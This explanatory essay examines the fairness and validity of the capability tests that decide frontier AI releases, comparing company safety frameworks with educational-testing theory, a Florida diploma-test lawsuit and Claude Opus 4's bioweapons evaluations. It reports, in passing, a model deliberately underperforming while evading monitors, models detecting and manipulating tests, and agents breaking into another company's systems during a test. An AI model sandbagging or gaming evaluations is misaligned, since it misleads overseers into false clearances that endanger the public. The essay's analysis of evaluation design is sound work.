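# Fairness and validity of the AI capability evaluations that decide deployment

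## Evaluations that gate releases, and five criteria for judging a test

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Some are used for research or advertising. Others, called gating evaluations, help a developer or a government decide whether to release a system, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Gating evaluations mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers.

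The practice is based on policies that developers wrote for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the policies describe a dangerous level of ability, and the companies compare test results with it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lawmakers later used company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

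A licensing exam for nurses works in much the same way. Nobody can directly observe whether a person is fit to nurse, so an examiner sets tasks, picks a pass mark and acts on the score. Specialists in educational measurement have argued for decades over what makes acting on the score defensible. The language-testing scholar Antony Kunnan gathered the requirements into a framework of five criteria: validity, absence of bias, access, administration and social consequences.

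### From a threat to a decision

A gating evaluation starts with an account of how harm might occur. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then look for the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause it. They do this for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. The framework treats the last of these together with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers never intended.

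That smallest set of abilities becomes the capability threshold, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer or government says it will require stronger measures. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google's threshold is the point at which a model gives people of low to medium means enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, so it depends on what those tools are assumed to be. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for systems that could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could show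 a large uplift against Google's baseline and a smaller one against Anthropic's.

Developers can't run the threat itself as a test, so they use harmless or contained tasks instead. They also use a cut score, the score at which a test result changes the decision, in place of the threshold. Google calls its tasks "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold for them below the critical level. The gap is a safety buffer, meant to ensure that a model reaches the alert threshold before it can pass the critical level between two assessments. An alert threshold can simply be a percentage of tasks solved, but it may also draw on expert opinion.

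Anthropic no longer commits in advance to particular tests. In its policy, the company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that a drawback of this flexibility is that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is the fullest recent example of such a test. It tested whether Astra had reached the threshold OpenAI calls Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench,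 a test of writing working attacks from flaws already known. A perfect score could mean that the model was highly skilled or that it had already seen the answers, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both.

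How hard the testers try matters as much as which tasks they choose. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. OpenAI's published results come from testing Astra with the access OpenAI grants to vetted defenders, not the more restricted version that most customers get. Google points out that outsiders may put more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and concludes that the evaluations should err on the side of caution. Anthropic's online log of policy changes (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though the company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

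The last step is the decision, and a model that reaches even the most serious threshold can still be released. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. It released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records. Reaching the threshold had delayed Astra, added safeguards and initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not prohibit releasing a Critical model, but it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Models at the lower level, High, need these safeguards before deployment, and models at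 the Critical level also need them during development.

### Who decides

In all three frameworks, the company that built the model also sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to deploy the model. The frameworks differ in how much information they include about the people involved.

Anthropic's policy is the most specific. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in appointing directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision. The policy requires outside review of a risk report if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that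 has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge the report's conclusions.

At OpenAI an internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and again from internal use to release, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company reported holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. The rules themselves are changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching levels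 that had been imaginary at the time. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models; OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems during a test in July.)

Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment. That seems right, and it matters more for Google than for a company with fixed cut scores, because Google warns that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

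### False clearance and false alarm

A gating evaluation can be wrong in two ways. A false clearance is a test result that indicates a system is below a capability threshold when it is above it, and a false alarm is the reverse.

The people most exposed to a false clearance are outsiders who could be harmed by an attack that the model made possible. They have no contract with the developer and no say in the test. Customers who have built on the model also lose if the developer must later withdraw it. The damage can be large because later protections depend on the test result. Under Google's framework, a model that has reached no threshold counts as acceptable for release for that reason alone. A falsely cleared model therefore misses the targeted safeguards and the review of remaining risk that would have followed a correct result.

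A test can falsely clear a model because testers elicited its abilities poorly or because the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform without the monitors catching it. OpenAI had told the model to do this, so the finding shows ability but is no evidence that Astra underperforms unprompted. It still removes one reason to trust a low score. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes the problem worse. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that models will be increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

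A false alarm delays the developer, reduces its sales, and deprives users of the system. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI had good grounds for placing Astra above the threshold, but a false alarm would cause the same disruption with no safety benefit. That disruption can also put people at risk. While a hospital's security team waits for access, attackers with other tools can exploit the flaws the team would have found.

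A wider safety buffer reduces false clearances but produces more false alarms. Choosing its width requires knowing how fast abilities grow between tests. Anthropic's early policy called for a fixed buffer of a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish such a buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. By February 2026, it reported that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold but published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. OpenAI also acted on doubt in August, when it tightened security before it had a final finding. Both companies chose to risk a false alarm, which is reasonable when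 the opposite error could be catastrophic, though it also takes up other people's time and limits their access.

### Kunnan's five criteria

Fairness here means the fairness of a test, whereas most writing on fairness in AI is about how a system treats the people it is applied to. Huggins-Manley, Booth and D'Mello, in *Toward Argument-Based Fairness with an Application to AI-Enhanced Educational Assessments*, mention software that guesses gender from faces and risk scores that inform criminal sentencing. A model could pass a fair capability evaluation and still serve some users badly, or treat every user alike but have been released because of a careless test. Huggins-Manley and colleagues themselves study software that rates job candidates from video interviews, so the AI is doing the testing, whereas in a gating evaluation it is being tested.

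Kunnan complained in *Fairness and justice for all*, a chapter published in 2000, that developers of language tests believed they were attending to fairness when they checked technical qualities such as validity and reliability, and that nobody had worked out fairness as a matter of social justice. Kunnan called for validity, access and justice, and by 2004 had expanded these into the five criteria.

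Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of test scores. A written quiz on road signs is good evidence that someone knows the signs but poor evidence that they can drive, so a licensing office that relied on it alone would be misusing a sound quiz. Kunnan treats reliability as part of validity, where reliability is the consistency of scores when the test is repeated, rescored or given in an equivalent form.

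Absence of bias means that a test does not penalise a group for anything other than the construct, which is the ability or property the test is meant to measure. An arithmetic problem that requires knowing how cricket is scored is harder for a child who has never seen a match than for a child who is equally good at arithmetic and plays cricket every weekend. Statisticians look for this kind of bias, called item bias, by comparing people of the same ability from different groups, because a difference in the groups' average scores does not establish it.

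Access concerns whether people can get to the test and show what they know. The obstacle may be a fee, a day's journey to the test centre, or the format, as when a blind student gets a history exam only in print. In *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) count familiarity with the type of question as part of access, and recommend practice for candidates who lack it. They add that once candidates have rehearsed the live questions, the scores no longer support the intended conclusion. OpenAI had the same worry about ExploitBench when it wrote new problems for Astra.

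Administration covers the conditions under which a test is taken and the security of its material. If an invigilator in one hall starts an exam twenty minutes late but still collects the papers on time, the candidates there have less time than everyone else, which makes their exam harder regardless of the questions.

The last criterion, social consequences, covers how using a test affects people and institutions, and whether those it harms have any remedy. Rodriguez and Thurlow consider a reading test meant to identify pupils who need extra help. They say school authorities should not use the test, however good its technical quality, if it selects 80 to 90 percent of the students of colour in a large school population, mostly from nonimmigrant families, and 10 percent of the white students.

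### Where consequences belong: Messick, Kane and the *Standards*

That verdict is contestable, and the theory behind the five criteria is largely an argument about cases like it.

The profession's reference work is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists issue jointly. The definition of validity given above follows the 2014 edition. It attaches validity to an interpretation and a use, so nobody can certify a test as valid once and for all. The same edition sets out four views of fairness, which Rodriguez and Thurlow list: equitable treatment during testing, lack of measurement bias, access to the construct, and validity of individual scores for their intended use. These match four of Kunnan's criteria fairly closely. The fifth, social consequences, has no counterpart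 on the list because the *Standards* treat consequences mainly as evidence about validity.

They owe that treatment to Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who argued from the 1970s onward that nobody can judge a test apart from the consequences of using it. Messick wrote in 1975 that a proposal to use a test calls for an appraisal of its probable consequences, including "what it makes more likely". In Messick's mature theory, consequences are part of validity, but a bad outcome counts against a test's validity only when it stems from a defect in the measurement, because the test either leaves out part of the construct or picks up something extraneous.

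Under this restriction, the verdict on the reading test depends on why its results are lopsided. If the passages assume a background that many of the pupils do not share, the test is flawed and should be rejected under Messick's theory. If the schools failed to teach those pupils to read, the scores may be accurate and the injustice lies in the schooling. Rodriguez and Thurlow would drop the test in both cases. One can reply that in the second case the test has identified pupils who need help, and that dropping it would leave them without that help. Whether to keep it depends on what happens to the children it selects, which cannot be determined from the test's statistical properties.

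In 1992, Michael Kane, another American measurement theorist, first set out a way to argue for a test's validity step by step. The test's users state the chain of inferences that leads from a performance to a decision, name the assumption behind each inference, and look for evidence that would support or refute it. The usual inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The conclusion is only as strong as the weakest of them. The argument also covers the values attached to the possible outcomes, intended or not.

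The scoring in Astra's assessment is sound, because an attack program either works on its target or fails. Generalisation goes from results on 20 flaws in one piece of browser software to flaws of that type in general, and extrapolation goes from the test bench to defended systems in the real world. OpenAI supported the extrapolation with expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. These are much better evidence than a benchmark score, but they still cover few targets, while the threshold refers to many critical systems. Moving from a finding about ability to a decision to release requires a different kind of evidence. Part of OpenAI's evidence for this step was that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how many people will try, how often,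 and how much harm one success would do. No capability evaluation measures those things, and the argument for releasing Astra most needed outside evidence at this step.

### Xi's three views of fairness and validity

If validity already includes consequences, it is unclear what "fairness" adds. In 2010 the language-testing researcher Xiaoming Xi sorted the existing answers into three, which Huggins-Manley and colleagues summarise. The first treats fairness as a quality separate from validity, which examiners attend to at particular stages, for instance by arranging accommodations for disabled candidates. The second treats fairness as the broader idea, so that a fair test must be valid, offer access and serve justice. Xi gives Kunnan's work as the example. The third, which Xi prefers and finds in the 1999 edition of the *Standards*, makes fairness part of validity. On this view, a test is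 unfair when its scores mean different things for different groups, and an accusation of unfairness is a rebuttal to one of the links in Kane's chain.

Xi's preference is practical, because an examiner can check whether scores have comparable meaning across groups, while it isn't obvious that anyone could finish "promoting justice". Huggins-Manley and colleagues grant this but object that the approach makes unfairness matter only when it threatens validity. They also object that it shuts out parents and teachers who cannot follow a technical validity argument, and that it can allow a test whose construct favours one culture, provided the test measures that construct equally well in everybody. They propose a separate fairness argument, in which the people affected agree on claims and the developers then assemble evidence. For a primary-school reading test, one such claim was that the content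 reflects the daily lives of Black American pupils, and one piece of evidence was that five of those pupils had helped to write the texts. The proposal's weak point is the choice of participants, since a developer can get the claims it wants by picking people who will agree to them.

Kunnan (2022) still listed as unsettled whether fairness includes validity or validity includes fairness. The choice directly affects gating evaluations. Under Xi's preferred view, an evaluation that measured every company's models equally well would be fair, with no further inquiry needed. Kunnan's view would also require asking how the resulting decisions affect people who never took the test. A wrong result on a school exam usually hurts the test-taker first, but the harm from a false clearance or false alarm about an AI model falls on developers, customers and strangers, none of whom were tested.

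## Florida's diploma test and whether its fairness rules carry over to AI

*Debra P. v. Turlington* was a class action over a Florida literacy test. In four main rulings between 1979 and 1984, the courts required the state to give adequate notice of the test and to show that it covered what the schools had taught. Whether those rules apply to AI evaluations that decide deployment depends on the several reasons the judges gave for them.

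### The test and who failed it

Florida's legislature passed a school accountability law in 1976 and amended it in 1978 to require pupils to pass a test of "functional literacy" to earn a high-school diploma. Pupils who had earned enough credits but failed the test would get a certificate of completion instead. The test's first version had 117 questions on 24 practical skills, such as reading maps, filling in forms and working out sales tax.

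In October 1977, 115,901 pupils took both sections of the test, and 36% failed at least one of them. The trial judge, George Carr, in *Debra P. v. Turlington*, set out the results by race in July 1979:

| Result | Black pupils | White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one section, October 1977 | 78% | 25% |
| Failed mathematics, October 1977 | 77% | 24% |
| Failed communications, October 1977 | 26% | 3% |
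| Failed at least one section on second attempt, autumn 1978 | 74% | 25% |
| Failed mathematics on third attempt, spring 1979 | 60% | 36% |
| Final-year pupils who had still not passed, May 1979 | 20% | 1.9% |

A pupil without a diploma could not enter any of Florida's nine public universities and could compete for only about a tenth of state government jobs. One expert calculated that withholding diplomas from the black pupils who had failed twice would cut black college attendance by 20%. Carr thought the label "functionally illiterate" did even more damage. Witnesses knew of at least eleven definitions of functional literacy, and Carr agreed with one witness that the programme's biggest flaw was its name.

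### Notice and proof of teaching

The pupils' lawyers challenged the test itself and mostly lost. Carr found that it matched the state's definition of functional literacy. Some questions had settings unfamiliar to certain racial groups, but Carr considered the effect minor and rejected the claim of item bias.

Florida told the class of 1979 about the test requirement only after they had completed ten years of compulsory schooling, and it tested skills from grades they had finished long before. Experts testified that four to six years should pass between announcing the objectives and withholding diplomas. Black pupils in that class had also spent their first four years in segregated schools with worse buildings, materials and courses. Carr concluded that the state was punishing them for a deficit it had created, and barred it for four years from using the test to deny diplomas. Florida could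 still use the same scores to choose pupils for remedial classes, which illustrates why, under the *Standards*, validity applies to a particular use of a test.

In *Debra P. v. Turlington*, Fay (1981) upheld the ban for the appeal court and added the requirement that the test cover what schools taught. Florida had admitted before the trial that its education department never checked whether schools taught the tested skills. Fay accepted that the test was probably a good test of what pupils should know, "but not necessarily of what they had an opportunity to learn". When the Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, Judge Tjoflat objected that a federal court had ordered Florida to give diplomas to people who were functionally illiterate.

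### Why the courts later upheld the test

Florida then hired a consulting firm, IOX, to find out what its schools taught. The firm sent a survey to all 65,000 teachers in the state, and 47,000 replied. Every school district filed a report, teams visited each district to check it, and 3,200 pupils answered a questionnaire. From the teachers' answers, the state calculated that pupils had an average of 2.7 opportunities to master the skills. Between 90% and 99% of the pupils surveyed said their schools had taught these skills.

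The pupils' experts pointed out that the survey covered only 1981–82, although the class of 1983 had started school in 1971. One of them also found that teachers reported teaching fewer of the skills in the districts where most pupils failed. In the second trial judgment, *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1983), Carr replied that nobody could prove what each of more than 100,000 pupils had learned in class. Carr considered it enough that the skills were in the official curriculum and that most teachers recognised that they should teach them. Carr gave even more weight to the five attempts each pupil had at the test, with remedial help in between.

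Black pupils made up about 20% of the student body and 57% of those who had still not passed the test. Carr found that past segregation had not caused this gap, because the class of 1983 had attended integrated schools throughout and more than 90% of its black pupils had passed. Education Week (1983) reported that the state planned to deny diplomas to about 1,300 pupils, two-thirds of them black.

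Anderson (1984), in *Debra P. v. Turlington*, affirmed the decision on appeal, despite doubts about how much the survey revealed about teaching before 1977. By then 99.5% of the black pupils in the class of 1983 had passed communications and 91% had passed mathematics. Anderson also held that the threat of losing the diploma would help undo the effects of segregation by motivating pupils and teachers. He admitted to "a heavy sense of discomfort" that discrimination might still have caused a pupil to fail, but concluded that reducing illiteracy outweighed that unfairness.

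The claim about motivation was the weakest part of the ruling. Scores had risen, but Carr had complained in 1979 that Florida never did equating studies, which compare the difficulty of successive versions of a test. Without them, nobody could tell whether the early gains came from better teaching or easier tests. The pupils' lawyer, Stephen Hanlon, told Education Week (1984) that black pupils' later gains were not necessarily due to the diploma rule either.

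By late 1983 at least 19 states required a similar test (Walton, 1984), so the case had a wide influence. S. E. Phillips, in a chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement*, traces the requirement about teaching into the 1985, 1999 and 2014 editions of the *Standards*. Phillips also describes *GI Forum*, a Texas case from 2000, in which 85% of white pupils, 55% of black pupils and 59% of Hispanic pupils passed a graduation test on the first attempt. The judge upheld the test because Texas had given five years' notice before graduation, published its curriculum and allowed eight attempts. Courts have generally required equal opportunity in testing but not equal results.

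### The reasons behind the rules

The notice rule exists mainly to protect pupils from harm. Florida had compelled children to attend school and led them to expect a diploma if they passed their courses. Fay treated that expectation as a form of property, which a state cannot take away without a fair process.

Equal treatment is a separate reason. Every pupil in the class of 1979 could complain of short notice, but only the black pupils could also complain that the state had given them an inferior education because of their race.

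A score can be accurate even when the test breaks the rule about teaching. If a school skips sales tax and a pupil then gets the sales-tax question wrong, the score is accurate, because the pupil can't work out sales tax. The injustice is that the pupil is penalized for the school's omission. Accuracy requires other things, such as questions that represent the skills properly and versions of equal difficulty. Fay nonetheless defended the rule partly on grounds of accuracy, reasoning that an unfair test cannot be rationally related to the state's purpose.

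The judges also weighed the public's interest in a sound decision. The pupils' lawyers wanted Florida to prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence. Carr required the state to show only that its case was more likely true than not, a standard that divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides. Carr reasoned that this standard was appropriate because the pupils' interest in their diplomas and the state's interest in good schooling were roughly equally important.

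### Who has a claim to fairness when a model takes the test

In a gating evaluation, the model takes the test, the decision applies to its developer, and the result affects users and the public. Each could have a fairness claim, but the reasons in *Debra P.* support some of those claims much better than others.

The argument against owing the model anything is that it has no diploma to lose, nobody made it attend school on the promise of one, and there is no good evidence that a bad label hurts it. Engineers who load a bridge girder until it snaps are not being unfair to the girder, but if they test it carelessly, they wrong the people who will cross the bridge. On this view, the concept of fairness does not apply to models, and the usual definitions seem to support that. *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (Center for Assessment, 2025) explains that the 2014 *Standards* define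 a fair test by how it works for the test takers and their personal characteristics. The profession wrote that definition for people. Treating models as people can also help companies avoid responsibility. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) cites a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, in which the company Character.ai argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech.

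This argument implies that the rule about teaching doesn't apply to AI. A model that can write a working cyberattack can do the same harm whether or not its developer meant to teach it how. But many of the other fairness rules still apply, because scores can't be compared if testers give one model better tools than another. Even if testers owe the models nothing, they must treat them alike to get accurate results.

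Developers have a better claim because, like the pupils, they can lose something valuable over a score, and they may have spent years and large sums relying on the published rules. If a government announces a new requirement when the model is finished, the developer is in much the same position as the class of 1979. Notice also lets a company learn which abilities will trigger restrictions and build the safeguards in advance. Developers lack this notice when the US government reviews their models against a classified benchmark.

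Florida published the skills it would test but kept the questions secret, so the precedent supports only telling developers the thresholds. The experts' delay of four to six years made sense for children, who learn arithmetic over many grades, but would be absurd for models that developers replace within months. No law compels anyone to build a frontier model, so a developer is closer to a graduate student, who chose to enrol, than to the Florida pupils. Fay distinguished the pupils from one such student, whose university had introduced a final examination after her course began. She lost her case, partly because she had refused the university's offer of a programme tailored to her needs, and Fay added that college and high-school students would have different expectations.

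Equal treatment is the stronger part of the developers' claim. Two companies whose models pose the same risk should face the same test and the same consequences, although under the approach in *GI Forum* a company could not complain merely because its models failed more often. The Florida courts let the state test public schools and exempt private ones, reasoning that it need not solve every problem at once. That reasoning is less convincing for AI because an untested model may be as dangerous as a tested one, whereas a private-school pupil who lacked the tested skills was no danger to the public.

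The public's claim matters most because the public stands to lose the most, as Tjoflat's objection shows. When Carr suspended the diploma rule, some pupils received diplomas without the skills the state wanted, and Florida could tolerate that for four years. But if a model that can help people build weapons were released because its developer had too little warning of the test, a procedural mistake would put strangers in danger. A government that gives poor notice might owe the developer money or a quick retest, but it shouldn't owe it a release. Carr's reasoning about proof leads to the same conclusion. When the possible harm to the public far outweighs the developer's loss, there is no reason to divide the risk of error equally, and the developer should have to show more than that its model is probably safe.

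A false alarm can also leave people exposed to harm, however, so strictness does not always serve the public. The public needs an accurate result and a decision that takes account of both kinds of error.

A model might also have a claim of its own if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, though nobody knows whether any current model does. The pupils' rights in *Debra P.* came from their interests, so the same reasoning would apply to a model that can suffer or want things. Testing could then wrong it directly, through distressing scenarios or deletion based on a careless test result. A tester who is unsure could reasonably take easy precautions, such as avoiding needless cruelty and keeping a copy of the model.

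Even so, such a claim would add little to the case for release. Surgeons have full moral status and must still pass their exams, and it isn't clear that a model benefits when a company sells access to it. It is also hard to say who would hold the claim. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed whether to measure a model as an individual, as a population or through the personas it adopts, and anyone trying to treat "the model" fairly would have to make the same choice.

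### Whether human tests mean anything for AI

Another objection is that a test designed for people may not measure an AI system accurately, even if testers know to whom they owe an accurate result. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may return a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Test makers try out questions on a sample of people and keep those that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, points out that this procedure does not guarantee that the test is valid for test takers that are not human. Sühr and colleagues express the problem with a standard model of how an answer depends on an underlying trait:

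Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on question *i*, ξ is the trait, αᵢ is the question's baseline score, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. A test has measurement invariance if test takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores regardless of their group. Item bias is a failure of this condition. For example, an anatomy question may have a high λ for clinical skill among medical students because those who study hardest tend to learn both anatomy and clinical skills, but a model that has memorised the textbook could answer it perfectly without any clinical skill.

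Personality test scores can be misleading when a model takes the test. On the questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues discuss, average human scores for each trait range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the questions are reversed, so "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" count in opposite directions. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore scores exactly 3 and looks like an ordinary person.

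The methods used to validate tests are still useful despite the objection, and Sühr and colleagues themselves suggest the *Standards* as a possible blueprint for AI testing. Researchers can still define the construct, check the test on the population it is for, and look for evidence that could prove the interpretation wrong. They can also do things with a model that they cannot do with a pupil, such as asking it the same question with the answers in a different order, or training several models on the same material before comparing them.

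The objection is also weaker against tests that observe the dangerous ability directly. If a model breaks into a hardened browser, evaluators can interpret the result without a sample of human hackers. The objection is stronger when a developer infers from a high score on a written biology exam that a model can guide someone through laboratory work, because any evidence linking book knowledge to practical skill comes from people.

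Some of the statistical methods will be hard to transfer to AI. Checks for invariance need many test takers. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them were derived from a few originals, and there are far fewer frontier models. Sühr and colleagues also discuss the defence that benchmarks rank models reliably even when individual scores are unstable. Reliable rankings help a researcher who wants to know which of two models is better, but a company deciding whether a model has passed a cut score needs the score itself to be reliable. For gating evaluations, the most useful thing to borrow from educational testing is probably Kane's step-by-step argument, which works even when there is only one model to test.

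### When the low score is the better result

Florida's pupils wanted high scores, but an AI developer may want a low score on a dangerous ability, because that can spare it delay, expensive safeguards and restrictions on sales. A company selling a security product, however, may be glad to advertise how well its model finds flaws. Where a high score triggers restrictions, several protections that worked for the pupils work badly or even have the opposite of their intended effect.

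Advance notice of the test gave Florida's pupils time to study, and those who studied got better at the skills the state cared about. But an AI developer that knows the exact questions could train its model to fail them while leaving the dangerous ability intact. Keeping the questions secret therefore protects against artificially low scores as well as artificially high ones.

Repeated attempts also mean something different in AI testing. A pupil who passes on the fifth attempt has probably learned the skill, so the state can ignore the four failures. If a model produces a working attack once in five attempts, it has shown that it can do so, and the four failures do not make it safe. Suppose each run of a test has an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. A developer that ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score would have a 41% chance of a false clearance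 (1 − 0.9⁵). Testers should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

An examiner can usually assume that a pupil who wants a diploma is trying, but in a gating evaluation much of the effort comes from the testers, through elicitation. A company that saves money on elicitation may also get the result it prefers without anyone falsifying a score.

Florida faced a similar problem when it had to investigate its own schools. The pupils' lawyers objected that the state had run the study, that the teachers knew its purpose and that the instructions pressured them to give favourable answers. Anderson accepted the results because the teachers had answered anonymously and because visiting teams had checked the district reports and knew that others might audit their work. A developer that tests its own model has at least as much reason to want a particular result, and Anthropic's policy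 requires an outside review only in certain cases.

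## The bioweapons evaluations of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its bioweapons evaluations had given mixed results. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the release the first real test of the company's policy.

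The case is mainly about validity. Anthropic had to use scores for written plans, quiz answers and computer tasks to judge whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

### A rule that treats doubt as danger

At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 safeguards had to withstand skilled attackers without state backing. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic started preparing Level 3 before any model required it, because the company saw a growing risk that upcoming models would reach the threshold.

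That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic required Level 3 for any model that reached the threshold or that it had not yet shown to be far enough below it, so a doubtful result also led to Level 3.

Anthropic described the tests in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known risks. Anthropic distinguished rule-out tests, designed to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, designed to show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

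### The uplift trial

In the main human trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

Anthropic reported that the control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and a group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Dividing by the control group's score gave an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

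Anthropic set two cut scores for uplift. It considered the risk acceptable at 2.8 times or less, and significantly higher at 5 times or more. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It did rule this out for Sonnet 4, which it released at Level 2.

The trial results support that caution. Anthropic did not define the ± figures in its account of the trial. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the cut score. If they are standard errors, the interval runs from below 1 to above 7. A slightly lower average in the control group would also have changed the result. If that average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8, the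 cut score.

The upper cut score, an uplift of 5 times, had a worse problem because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means the gain in score, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gain was 0.75. The trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could not show that a model had reached the upper cut score.

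Even so, few companies had done as much. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI had run one earlier, on GPT-4, with 100 participants. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), that trial found at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant.

### The supporting tests

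Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but that it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic set numerical or pass-fail criteria for the other tests aimed at the Level 3 threshold:

| Test | Cut score | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
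| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | One complete working design | None |

These results conflict, and Anthropic used its judgment to weigh them. The virology questions with images could no longer rule out dangerous capability, because the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average. Opus 4 scored slightly lower on the weapons questions than two older models, which had each scored 18, but Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

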